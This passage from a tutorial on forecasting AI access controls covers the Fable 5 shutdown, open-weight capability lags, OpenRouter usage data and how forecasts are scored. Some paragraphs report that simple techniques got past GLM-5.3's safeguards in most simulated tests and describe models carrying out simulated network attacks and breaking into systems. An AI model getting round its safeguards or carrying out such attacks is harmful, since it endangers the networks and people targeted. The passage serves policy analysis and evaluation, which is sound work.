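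When a rule requires a distinction that a provider can't or won't make, the provider excludes either too many people, as Pornhub did over age checks, or too few, as its foreign rivals did. A provider seems more likely to shut everyone out, as Anthropic did, if the authorities can easily act against it and the penalties are heavy. Anthropic might have built a nationality check instead if it had had several months' notice, so a forecast should account for how much time a rule allows as well as what it requires.

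The shutdown provides no evidence about how many foreign users would have circumvented a narrower block, because it left them no service to reach. They could only stop or switch to another model, and usage data from those weeks give some indication of which they did.

The order lasted only 18 days, which mattered more to its effect than any evasion rate. Suppose that on 12 June a forecaster had given it a 60 per cent chance of ending within a month. Even if nobody could evade it, she should have expected it to prevent, on average, only 40 per cent of use by mid-July. Lutnick could also still reverse the relaxation. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in his 26 June letter he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

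## Estimating the switch to open-weight models and foreign providers

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users could turn to other companies' models, including open-weight ones from China. Such substitution is harder to forecast than a smoker's switch to nicotine pouches, because the substitute keeps improving. If a block forces people onto a much weaker model in January, the models available to them by July may be almost as good as the one they lost. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far behind the substitute is and when it will catch up.

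### Measuring the gap on the right task

A forecaster can measure a capability gap in months by finding when a closed model (one that users can reach only through its provider) first performed as well as the best open-weight model does now. If the best open-weight model in October performs as well as a closed model from April, the gap is six months.

The size of the gap depends on the task. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compares the model with the leading American models on a simulated company network and on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser.

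| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Kimi K3's result as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | about 15% |
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0% |

In the earlier formula for capability lost, *q* is the substitute's quality as a fraction of the original's. These tests give values of 0.6, 0.15 or zero. For a control meant to stop attackers from taking over networks, the number of complete attacks is a better guide than the average step.

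The completion rates are rough, however. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. An attacker can also try again, and if each attempt with Kimi K3 had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt with a leading model. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas repeated failures on a real network might alert someone. Repetition also wouldn't help with the browser flaws if the model lacks the necessary skill.

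The testers switched off the safeguards that a criminal with an ordinary account on an American service would face, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap for him is therefore smaller than in the table, and a weaker model that carries out his requests could be more useful to him if the stronger one refuses them.

To convert a gap in months into a gap in capability, a forecaster also needs to know how fast closed models are improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough for tasks that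 take a person less than eight hours, so restricting access to closed models for those tasks would deny users almost no capability.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models using a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because nobody had published a better open-weight model.

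The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when a better open-weight model comes out. It is lowest on release day, so measuring it then understates how long people usually wait for a given ability. Epoch AI instead averaged the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. The average was four months when an open-weight model counted as level unless the closed one was significantly better, and six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

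Some other measurements cover narrower abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests hacking, as does an index that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The online post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks of various abilities, and separates the benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| What the researchers tested | Source | Lag |
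|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| Length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Separate hacking skills, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, mid-2026 | AISI | up to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | 6–7 months |
| Various abilities, public questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
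| Various abilities, private questions | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Developers can tune a model to test questions that are public. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models may do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the leaders on public tests than they are. Private tests are therefore probably better for predicting what someone could do with these models on an unfamiliar real network.

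A forecaster also has to account for which substitutes a user is willing to use. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. A company that refuses to use Chinese models therefore faces a gap nearly twice as long.

Extending the trend in past lags can give a wrong forecast. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated from another Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in his title. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka measured a lag of three months. The longer series also moved in opposite directions. AISI's hacking lag fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 in 2026, while Epoch's general lag rose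 from about three months to four.

A safer method is to take the date when a closed model first had the ability and add a range of lags measured on similar tasks. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the hacking index that Mantell and Stewart describe, while the leading closed models scored 171. If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should reach 171 around April or May 2027. AISI's full range of 4 to 10 months gives a forecast of February to August. Even August could be too early, since AISI warns that its results don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

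### Why market shares do not measure substitution

The most quoted figures on actual use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. It measures use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by a technology investor, reports that Chinese models handled more than 60 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in July 2026. A year earlier, American models had handled about 70 per cent.

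Access controls can't explain most of this shift. Minevich also reports that Chinese models processed 58 per cent of American firms' tokens on the platform, and those firms can buy nearly all American models. Price is a more likely reason, since one DeepSeek model cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As in a difference-in-differences study, the rate of switching among customers whom a control doesn't affect is a rough estimate of how much switching would have happened without it.

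Short-term prices can also distort the shares. Xiaomi, whose model ranked first by volume in July, had cut its prices by up to 99 per cent in May. A free trial or a very low price attracts experiments and bulk jobs that nobody would otherwise have run, so the tokens they use don't replace use of another model.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. A hospital or bank with a contract for one company's model may take months to switch.

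Tokens are a poor unit for comparing work done by different models. *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days*, an analysis of OpenRouter's data, notes that GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 16,000. If each model did half of the tasks, GLM-5.2 would account for 72 per cent of the tokens. Token share can also differ widely from share of spending. Minevich puts Anthropic at about 12 per cent of tokens but roughly half of all spending.

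Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to gain mostly in repetitive automation. Someone who switches to a cheaper model to process a million invoices adds far more to that model's share of OpenRouter usage than a criminal who uses it to plan one attack. If the criminal runs the model on his own computer, OpenRouter doesn't record his use. OpenRouter's shares may therefore overstate substitution in the whole market while missing the cases that safety controls are supposed to prevent.

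### What happened to use in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after releasing them, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable for the rest of the month. Over the same weeks, use of Z.ai's GLM models on OpenRouter rose about fivefold. The shutdown may have led users to switch, but Z.ai also announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June and published its weights the next day, which could explain the rise too.

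*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* takes its weekly figures from OpenRouter's data. The Chinese developers in the table are DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai.

| Week | Total traffic, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic, trillion tokens | Combined share of five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 67% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 68% |
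| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 67% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 66% |

The figures don't fully support the analysis's conclusion that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. Anthropic's traffic fell only compared with the week of Fable 5's launch, and it ended the month about a fifth higher than it began. The combined share of the Chinese developers hardly moved, so GLM's gain may have come largely from other Chinese models. Shares also change a lot without a shutdown. DeepSeek's fell by more than four percentage points between the first two weeks, a larger drop than Anthropic's.

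The weekly table puts GLM's share at zero before GLM-5.2 came out, but the daily figures show its predecessor, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or just under 2 per cent of the total. The weekly table seems to count only the new model. Including GLM-5.1 would make GLM's rise smaller, and the combined Chinese share would still not show a lasting increase.

The most informative data come from 13 to 15 June, when Fable 5 was unavailable and GLM-5.2 had not yet appeared. GLM traffic on those days was 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, below its earlier average. It jumped to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June. This timing suggests that users switched because of the new model rather than the shutdown. The evidence is limited, since two of the three days fell on a weekend and some companies may have needed longer to react.

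GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted customers whenever it was released. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described it as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that costs roughly half as much to run.

The traffic figures still give a rough upper limit on the shutdown's contribution to GLM's growth. Between the second and fourth weeks of June, GLM's traffic grew by about 1.9 trillion tokens a week, while Anthropic's fell by about 0.3 trillion. If all of Anthropic's lost traffic had gone to GLM, it would explain about a sixth of GLM's growth. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept its 20.7 per cent share of a growing market, its loss was about 1 trillion tokens, or half of GLM's growth. The shutdown's contribution could therefore be anywhere from nothing to about half, and the upper end assumes that Anthropic could have kept the share it reached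 in a launch week.

None of this shows how many Fable 5 users switched to an open-weight model. Many could have gone back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic still offered, and that wouldn't change the company's total. Users also had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5, so the episode is a poor guide to how companies would respond to losing a model they had used for a year. A better study would follow individual accounts and compare customers who used Fable 5 in those three days with similar customers who didn't.

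The data do show how quickly people can adopt a substitute. GLM traffic rose more than tenfold in the two days to 17 June, and GLM-5.2 had largely replaced its predecessor within three days of its announcement. Customers who can change models by editing a setting take only days to switch, but they have to wait longer for a good enough substitute to exist.

### Does restriction backfire?

Critics argue that access controls push people towards models with less supervision. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies this argument to restrictions that offer no supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. He expects these restrictions to shift use from auditable services to private computers, foreign providers and smuggled hardware.

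There is good evidence that the substitutes have weaker protections. AISI's hacking tests met little resistance from the open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic paper (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but AISI does not, and its findings support the same conclusion.

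The evidence that restrictions cause people to switch is weaker. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people break workplace bans, but not how many would have used the tools without a ban or whether they ended up with more dangerous ones. As with heroin after OxyContin was reformulated, the harm depends on who switches and to what. A programmer who switches to a less supervised model to fix a website, for example, adds little risk.

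Critics also say that restrictions speed up foreign development. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access of Anthropic's Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June shutdown cut off allied governments and businesses without warning, and they recommend open-weight models as one hedge against another shutdown. Both examples show that restrictions create demand for alternatives, but not that the alternatives arrived sooner as a result.

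Chip controls may have pushed Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently, as Minevich argues. But Pukar Hamal, the head of a security company, says in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the advanced chips and data for a competitive leading model. The measured lags can't settle this, because they have moved in different directions on different tests, and nobody can observe how they would have moved without controls.

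Restricting access could also lengthen the gap by making it harder for rivals to train on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), says that distilled models don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic disputes this, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly on the browser flaws. If so, developers who copy a leading model may still fall well short of it on the most dangerous tasks. But this explanation is a guess about how Kimi K3 was trained, since the test measured only its performance.

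Supporters of restriction reply that its purpose is a delay of some months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations from April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also say that a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had arrived by September, about five months after Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its restricted release worked, and the vulnerabilities found were not necessarily fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that leading models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

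Some dangerous abilities have stayed out of reach of open-weight models for longer than the general lag would suggest. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but the leading models still did better. On other tasks, the leading models no longer have a head start. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

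Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a good enough model on private hardware could transform much of the criminal economy, even if it is not the best available. His argument is strongest for attackers who need routine help with many steps. Controls on the leading models do little to stop these attackers, but they can still delay someone who needs an ability that only those models have.

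Access controls can delay defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. A forecaster who counts only delayed attackers will overestimate a control's benefit if it also excludes many defenders.

The two sides are partly talking about different people. The delay is valuable when it stops someone who would have succeeded with the closed model despite its safeguards, while the harm from displacement comes from moving people those safeguards would have stopped. A forecast needs to estimate the size of both groups.

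### A control that shortens its own gap

Suppose a company restricts access to a model from the day it is ready, and an equally capable open-weight model appears eight months later. Without the restriction, 100 groups would misuse the company's model. The restriction stops 70 of them until the open-weight model appears, so it prevents 70 × 8 = 560 group-months of misuse.

Now suppose the restriction prompts rivals to work faster, so the open-weight model arrives after six months. The control then prevents 70 × 6 = 420 group-months, a quarter fewer.

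The earlier arrival may also help groups that the control never held back. Suppose safeguards on the closed model would have stopped another 50 groups even without the control, but nothing stops them from misusing the open-weight model. They now start two months sooner, which adds 100 group-months of misuse. The net benefit falls to 320 group-months, 43 per cent less than the original 560.

In general,

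net benefit = *m* × (*G* − *d*) − *w* × *d*

where *G* is the gap in months without the control's influence, *d* is the number of months by which the control shortens it, *m* is the number of groups that the control stops, and *w* is the number that only the open-weight model would help.

| Months by which the control shortens the gap | Net benefit if *w* = 0 | Net benefit if *w* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
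| 0 | 560 | 560 |
| 2 | 420 | 320 |
| 4 | 280 | 80 |
| 5 | 210 | −40 |

With *w* at 50, the control does more harm than good if it shortens the gap by more than about 4.7 months. No study has measured *d* for any AI control, so a forecaster should try several values, including negative ones for a control that slows rivals.

The formula treats every month as equally valuable, which may be wrong if defenders are using the time to fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, 25 per cent will be left after six months and 16 per cent after eight. Attackers who get the open-weight model after six months instead of eight would then find over 50 per cent more flaws.

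A control's benefit also depends on when it starts. The gap is measured from the day the closed model first has the ability, so a control that begins three months later has only five months left to work. If it then shortens the gap by two months, it loses 40 per cent of its benefit even when *w* is zero, and 69 per cent when *w* is 50.

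## Putting a forecast together and scoring it

Suppose the three leading American AI companies each release a new frontier model only to verified customers in approved countries, and on the same day withdraw their older models everywhere else. One country where many programmers rely on these services is not approved. Forecasting this case requires the same decisions as forecasting a real one.

### The question and the comparison cases

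The excluded group is everyone who writes software for a living in that country. It doesn't include the country's citizens abroad, because the rule is based on location. A separate forecast should estimate the chance that at least one person who wants the models for cyberattacks gets access.

The outcome to predict is how much programming work the group does with AI in the twelfth month, compared with what it would have done without the rule. One unit of use is a fixed number of finished tasks, because models need very different numbers of tokens for the same task. Without the rule, the group would do 1,000 units a month, 600 with the three companies' models and 400 with foreign and open-weight models that the rule doesn't cover.

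In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster looks up what happened in similar past cases, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. The closest cases here are the American age checks on pornography sites and the British blocks on piracy sites. In both, people already used the service regularly, could no longer reach it in the normal way, and had other services to turn to. China's Instagram block is a guide to the upper end of how much evasion to expect, because its users had no close substitute. Prohibition and cigarette taxes are poor comparisons because nobody can disable alcohol or cigarettes after selling them. Italy's ChatGPT ban looks like the best match, but nobody measured how many Italians kept using the service.

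### From starting values to a result

The estimate for **circumvention** starts at 30 per cent of the 600 units, the earlier figure for regular users who still have a close substitute. The identity check should lower it. Resellers who handle the check for their customers and the money programmers earn with the models should raise it. No study measures the size of these effects, so the estimate stays at 30 per cent, with a range of 10 to 60.

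**Cessation** accounted for 21 per cent of the time on complying sites in the American study. Fewer programmers will probably give up, because they still have to finish their work. The forecast therefore uses 15 per cent, with a range of 5 to 30.

**Substitution** accounts for the remaining 55 per cent. For ordinary programming, the substitutes are worth perhaps 80 per cent of the original models, with a range of 60 to 95.

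| What happens to the use | Units | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|
| Already with providers outside the rule | 400 | 40% |
| Circumvention | 180 | 18% |
| Substitution | 330 | 33% |
| Cessation | 90 | 9% |

The group's AI use therefore falls by 90 units, or 9 per cent. The 330 units that move to weaker models lose a fifth of their value, equivalent to another 66 units. The total capability lost is 90 + 66 = 156 units, or 15.6 per cent.

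The next table changes one input at a time. When circumvention changes, the rest of the 600 units still divides 55 to 15 between substitution and cessation. When cessation changes, circumvention stays at 30 per cent.

| Input | Range | Fall in use | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use with the three companies | 45–75% | 6.8–11.3% | 11.7–19.5% |
| Circumvention | 60–10% | 5.1–11.6% | 8.9–20.1% |
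| Cessation | 5–30% | 3–18% | 10.8–22.8% |
| Quality of substitutes | 95–60% | 9% | 10.7–22.2% |

The fall in use depends most on cessation. Capability lost depends about equally on cessation, circumvention and the quality of the substitutes, but only because the task is ordinary programming. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack about 15 per cent as often as the leading American models. If the substitutes' quality were 15 per cent here, capability lost would rise to 37 per cent. The choice of task can therefore matter more than any of the behavioural estimates.

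Because the inputs multiply, it is better to combine their errors as ratios. Setting all four to their extremes would give too wide a range, since they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. For each row, the forecaster divides the low result by the central one, takes the logarithm and squares it. She then adds the squares, takes the square root and converts the answer back into a ratio. She does the same for the high results. If each input has a 90 per cent chance of lying in its range, this gives a rough 90 per cent range of 2.5 to 19 per cent for the fall in use and 7 to 29 per cent for capability lost.

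The method assumes the errors are independent. But if the substitutes are better than expected, fewer people will stop and those who switch will lose less. Both errors would make the forecast of capability lost too high, so the true range is probably wider than the method gives.

### The path over the first year

The figures so far give the level at which use settles. At first, resellers may not be ready and some programmers may not have chosen a new model. Suppose use falls by 20 per cent on the first day, then closes half the remaining gap to its final level every two months, with all of the recovery coming from more circumvention. Suppose also that the substitutes take six months to match the restricted models as they were at launch, which is within the range of measured lags.

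| Months after the start | Fall in use | Capability lost, against the newest restricted models | Capability lost, against the restricted models at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 21.1% | 18.9% |
| 6 | 10.4% | 17.0% | 10.4% |
| 12 | 9.2% | 15.8% | 9.2% |

The third column, which suits a control meant to keep a rival behind, assumes that the restricted models keep improving, so the substitutes stay at 80 per cent of their quality. The last column suits a control meant to delay a particular ability. After six months, people who switched have that ability, so the only remaining loss comes from people who stopped.

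### How well estimates travel between fields

Results from one setting are often a poor guide to another. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the economist Eva Vivalt discussed how studies in development economics generalise surprisingly little across contexts.

For example, Barnes and colleagues planned their study of Australia's social media age limit to detect a halving of daily use. They cited the same two sources for that figure as for a 30 to 50 per cent drop in access to pornography sites after Britain introduced age checks. Anyone who had treated this planning assumption as a prediction would have greatly overestimated the fall, since daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds dropped by only 9 percentage points.

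*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this problem by estimating a model on data from some settings and using it to predict the results in a new one. The size of the miss is the transfer error. A forecaster can do a crude version with three cases of circumvention. After the blocks, complying pornography sites in America kept 59 per cent of the time users spent on them, British piracy sites kept 12 per cent of their visits in 2014, and Instagram in China kept 53 per cent of its daily posters. Predicting each figure from the average of the other two gives misses of 26.5, 44 and 17.5 percentage points, or 29 on average. Three cases are very few, and the figures measure different things, but an average miss that large is a good reason for a range as wide as 10 to 60.

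Andrews and colleagues also compared economic models with black-box algorithms, which find patterns without a theory of behaviour, at predicting the guaranteed sum of money people would accept in place of a gamble. The algorithms did better on new data from the same setting, but the economic models did better in new settings. If the same is true of access controls, a forecaster can be more confident carrying over the reasons people evade, such as what they stand to gain or lose, than a percentage that closely fits one product. The paper's forecast intervals are guaranteed only if the settings are independent draws from the same population, and AI controls may not belong to the same population as website blocks.

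### Adjusting for what is different about AI

**Few large buyers.** Averages work well for thousands of programmers but badly for a handful of companies. Suppose one outsourcing firm accounts for 300 of the 600 units and has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its access. Small users circumvent the rule for 30 per cent of the other 300 units, or 90. Total circumvention will be 390 units if the firm succeeds and 90 if it fails. The average is still 180, but that result can't occur. A forecaster should report the two outcomes with their probabilities, and study the firm. It can afford more elaborate evasion than a freelancer, but it also has more to lose and is easier for a provider to notice.

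**State support.** A government that supports evasion can pay for it and protect the people doing it from prosecution at home. Suppose five state-backed groups want a model, and this help raises each group's chance of getting it from 30 to 60 per cent. If they act independently, the expected number of successes doubles from 1.5 to 3, but the chance of at least one success rises only from 83 to 99 per cent. The size of the adjustment therefore depends on whether the forecast is about the number of successes or the chance of at least one. A government could also make evasion by ordinary users less likely, because it may want them to use domestic products. China, for example, restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips after the United States had allowed sales again.

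**Access that a provider can withdraw.** A provider may close an account within weeks, whereas a smuggled chip can work for years. Suppose an evader needs a month to replace a closed account. She has access 91 per cent of the time if accounts last ten months on average, and 67 per cent if they last two. A starting estimate of 30 per cent of use, taken from a field without closures, would then fall to about 27 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second.

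This advantage depends on the provider continuing to check. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) points out that a provider that verifies a customer once and stores the result may not notice when someone else takes over the account. Continuously monitoring behaviour might detect the change. A forecaster should therefore make a smaller reduction for a service that checks people only at sign-up.

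**Easier evasion through AI.** AI tools may make a control easier to evade, and more people would then find evasion worthwhile. The increase depends on how many people were already close to doing so. Suppose 30 per cent of use is valuable enough to justify a cost of $60 a month, and 45 per cent would justify $30. Halving the cost would raise circumvention from 30 to 45 per cent, reduce the fall in use from 9 to about 7 per cent, and lower the capability lost to about 12 per cent. Providers can also use AI to detect evaders, so AI could raise or lower circumvention overall. If the price of verified accounts falls while the number sold rises, evasion has probably become cheaper to supply.

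All four adjustments are judgements, because nobody has measured them for AI access. A forecaster should write down the forecast before and after each one, so she can later see which helped.

### Five ways to misread the evidence

A count of closed accounts can be far larger than the number of people a rule affects. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* gives a preliminary estimate of 1,194,000 young people affected by the age limit, so the 4.7 million accounts that eSafety counted would average almost four each. Losing an account also didn't always end a child's access. In eSafety's survey, 35 per cent of the children who had held accounts said they had lost one because of the law, but only about a quarter had none left three months later. A forecaster can recognise a misleading count when it rises with the enforcer's effort while nothing else suggests more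 evasion.

News reports about VPNs often give a growth rate without saying how many people used one before. Barnes and colleagues cite rises of more than 1,000 per cent in some VPN subscriptions after Britain's Online Safety Act. If 0.5 per cent of people had subscribed before, a 1,000 per cent rise would bring the share to 5.5 per cent, and some of those subscribers would want a VPN for reasons unrelated to the Act. In Australia, only 2 to 3 per cent of the under-16s in Barnes and colleagues' study reported using a VPN or a similar service to reach the platforms, while most had kept using their own accounts.

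Providers see only their own part of the market. In the imaginary case, the three companies would see use from the country fall by 70 per cent, while the group's total use fell by only 9 per cent. Pornhub's own records would have overstated the effect in the same way. A very large effect in a complying provider's own records is a warning sign that the overall effect may be much smaller.

Early results can mislead in either direction. A forecast from the first month of Brown and colleagues' data would have underestimated the effect of the age checks, which grew in the second month. In Australia, an early forecast would have overestimated compliance, which collapsed between the two surveys by Bursztyn and colleagues. No standard correction would fix both errors, and a forecaster needs at least two measurements to tell which way use is moving.

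Finally, an average over users can hide a few who account for much of the use. Suppose a survey in the imaginary country finds that only 10 per cent of independent programmers still use the restricted models. If the outsourcing firm has kept its access, circumvention is the firm's 300 units plus 10 per cent of the programmers' 300, or 55 per cent of the original use. A survey estimate far below the total traffic is a sign of this error.

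### Writing the forecast down

A forecaster can easily persuade herself afterwards that she expected whatever happened. To prevent this, she should record the forecast before the rule takes effect, along with the data that will settle it. For the imaginary case, the record could read:

> In the twelfth month, the group will do 9 per cent less programming work with AI than it would have without the rule (90 per cent range: 2.5 to 19). A survey will settle the forecast by following programmers in this country and in a similar approved country, starting before the rule. The forecast is void if the companies withdraw the rule or add the country to their list within the year.

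The last sentence matters because a forecast of behaviour can fail for political reasons. A forecast about the US government's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, for example, would have failed when the government lifted the order after 18 days. A forecaster who also wants to predict whether the rule will last should give that probability separately.

The data used to settle a forecast must be as reliable after the rule as before it. In Australia, parents' reports became less reliable. eSafety surveyed parents about their children's accounts for *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), and its later survey asked both children and parents about use. Among children who said they had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents definitely knew fell from 67.6 to 52.2 per cent. The number of such children fell by only 3 per cent, from 703 to 680, but the number whose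 parents definitely knew fell by 25 per cent. Anyone who relied on parents' definite answers would have concluded that use had fallen sharply, when most of the change was in how many parents knew about it.

The data must also be precise enough to test the forecast. Barnes and colleagues published their analysis plan before collecting follow-up data, so they could not choose a method to suit the results. Their main estimate was a difference of 5 percentage points in daily use between adolescents just under and just over sixteen. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −92 to +83 points, partly because only 87 adolescents were close enough to their sixteenth birthday to be included. Almost any forecast would have been compatible with an interval that wide.

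### Scoring the result

For a yes-or-no forecast, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that use will fall by more than 15 per cent. She scores 0.04 if it doesn't and 0.64 if it does. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

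A range needs a score that rewards precision but punishes false confidence. For a 90 per cent range, a common choice is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Again, a lower score is better. Suppose use falls by 5 per cent. The range of 2.5 to 19 contains the result and scores 16.5, which is its width. A rival who gave a range of 7 to 11 misses by 2 points, so she scores 4 for the width plus 40 for the miss, or 44. If use had fallen by 8 per cent, the rival would have scored 4 and won.

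The forecaster should also score each input separately, because errors in the inputs can cancel out. If the three companies turned out to have only 45 per cent of the group's use, and 20 per cent of that use stopped, the total would fall by exactly the predicted 9 per cent even though both inputs were wrong. The errors might not cancel out in the next forecast.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend moving forecasts towards smaller effects and giving more weight to people with a good record. Reducing the predicted fall by a fifth, for instance, would change it from 9 to about 7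 per cent. But that adjustment corrects people's guesses, so a forecast that starts from measured results may need less of it.

They also found that expertise in a field did not improve accuracy. The UCLA Anderson Review describes other research on forecasts of social change, in which forecasters who had published on the topic were more accurate, as were teams that included several disciplines. The two findings may conflict because the tasks and the definitions of expertise differed. Neither supports relying on an expert merely because she is confident.

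Researchers have begun to collect forecasts about access controls. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) invited predictions of the results of *Age-verification laws and adult websites* until 19 February 2026, more than three months before the paper's date.

The tipping model of Bursztyn and colleagues predicted long-run compliance of about 15 per cent among Australian teenagers. The June figure was about 5 per cent, so the model missed by about 10 percentage points. The simplest alternative, a forecast of no change from the spring figure of about 25 per cent, would have missed by about 20, twice as much. But this is only one case, and the forecast gave no date by which compliance would settle.

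### Using the American result to predict Australia's

A forecaster can also test the method on a rule whose effects are already known. The American age checks reduced time on the 25 largest adult sites by about 10 per cent. A forecaster who assumed the same proportional fall under the Australian age limit would have predicted that the share of children aged 10 to 15 who had used at least one of the platforms in the previous four weeks would drop from 85.9 per cent to 77.3 per cent. In eSafety's survey, the share after the limit was 81.5 per cent, so the prediction was 4.2 percentage points too low and the predicted fall was about twice the actual one.

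A forecaster who tried to improve on this could easily have done worse. In America, only 51 per cent of the time was spent on complying sites, and 21 per cent of that time stopped. The Australian law covered all the largest platforms and threatened heavy fines, so she might have assumed that every platform would comply. She would then have predicted a fall of 21 per cent, to 67.9 per cent of children, and missed by 13.6 points. She would have been wrong to assume that every platform covered by the law applied it, since half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had not yet asked for proof of age.

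The size of the miss depends heavily on which data settle the forecast.

| Australian measure | Comparison figure | Prediction (10% lower) | Result | Miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the past four weeks, ages 10–15 (eSafety) | 85.9% | 77.3% | 81.5% | 4.2 |
| Daily use, ages 14–15 (Barnes and colleagues) | 78% | 70.2% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Use in the past week, ages 14–15, spring (Bursztyn and colleagues) | 87.1% | 78.4% | 63.8% | 14.6 |
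| Use in the past week, ages 14–15, June (Bursztyn and colleagues) | about 98% (implied) | 88.2% | 92% | 3.8 |

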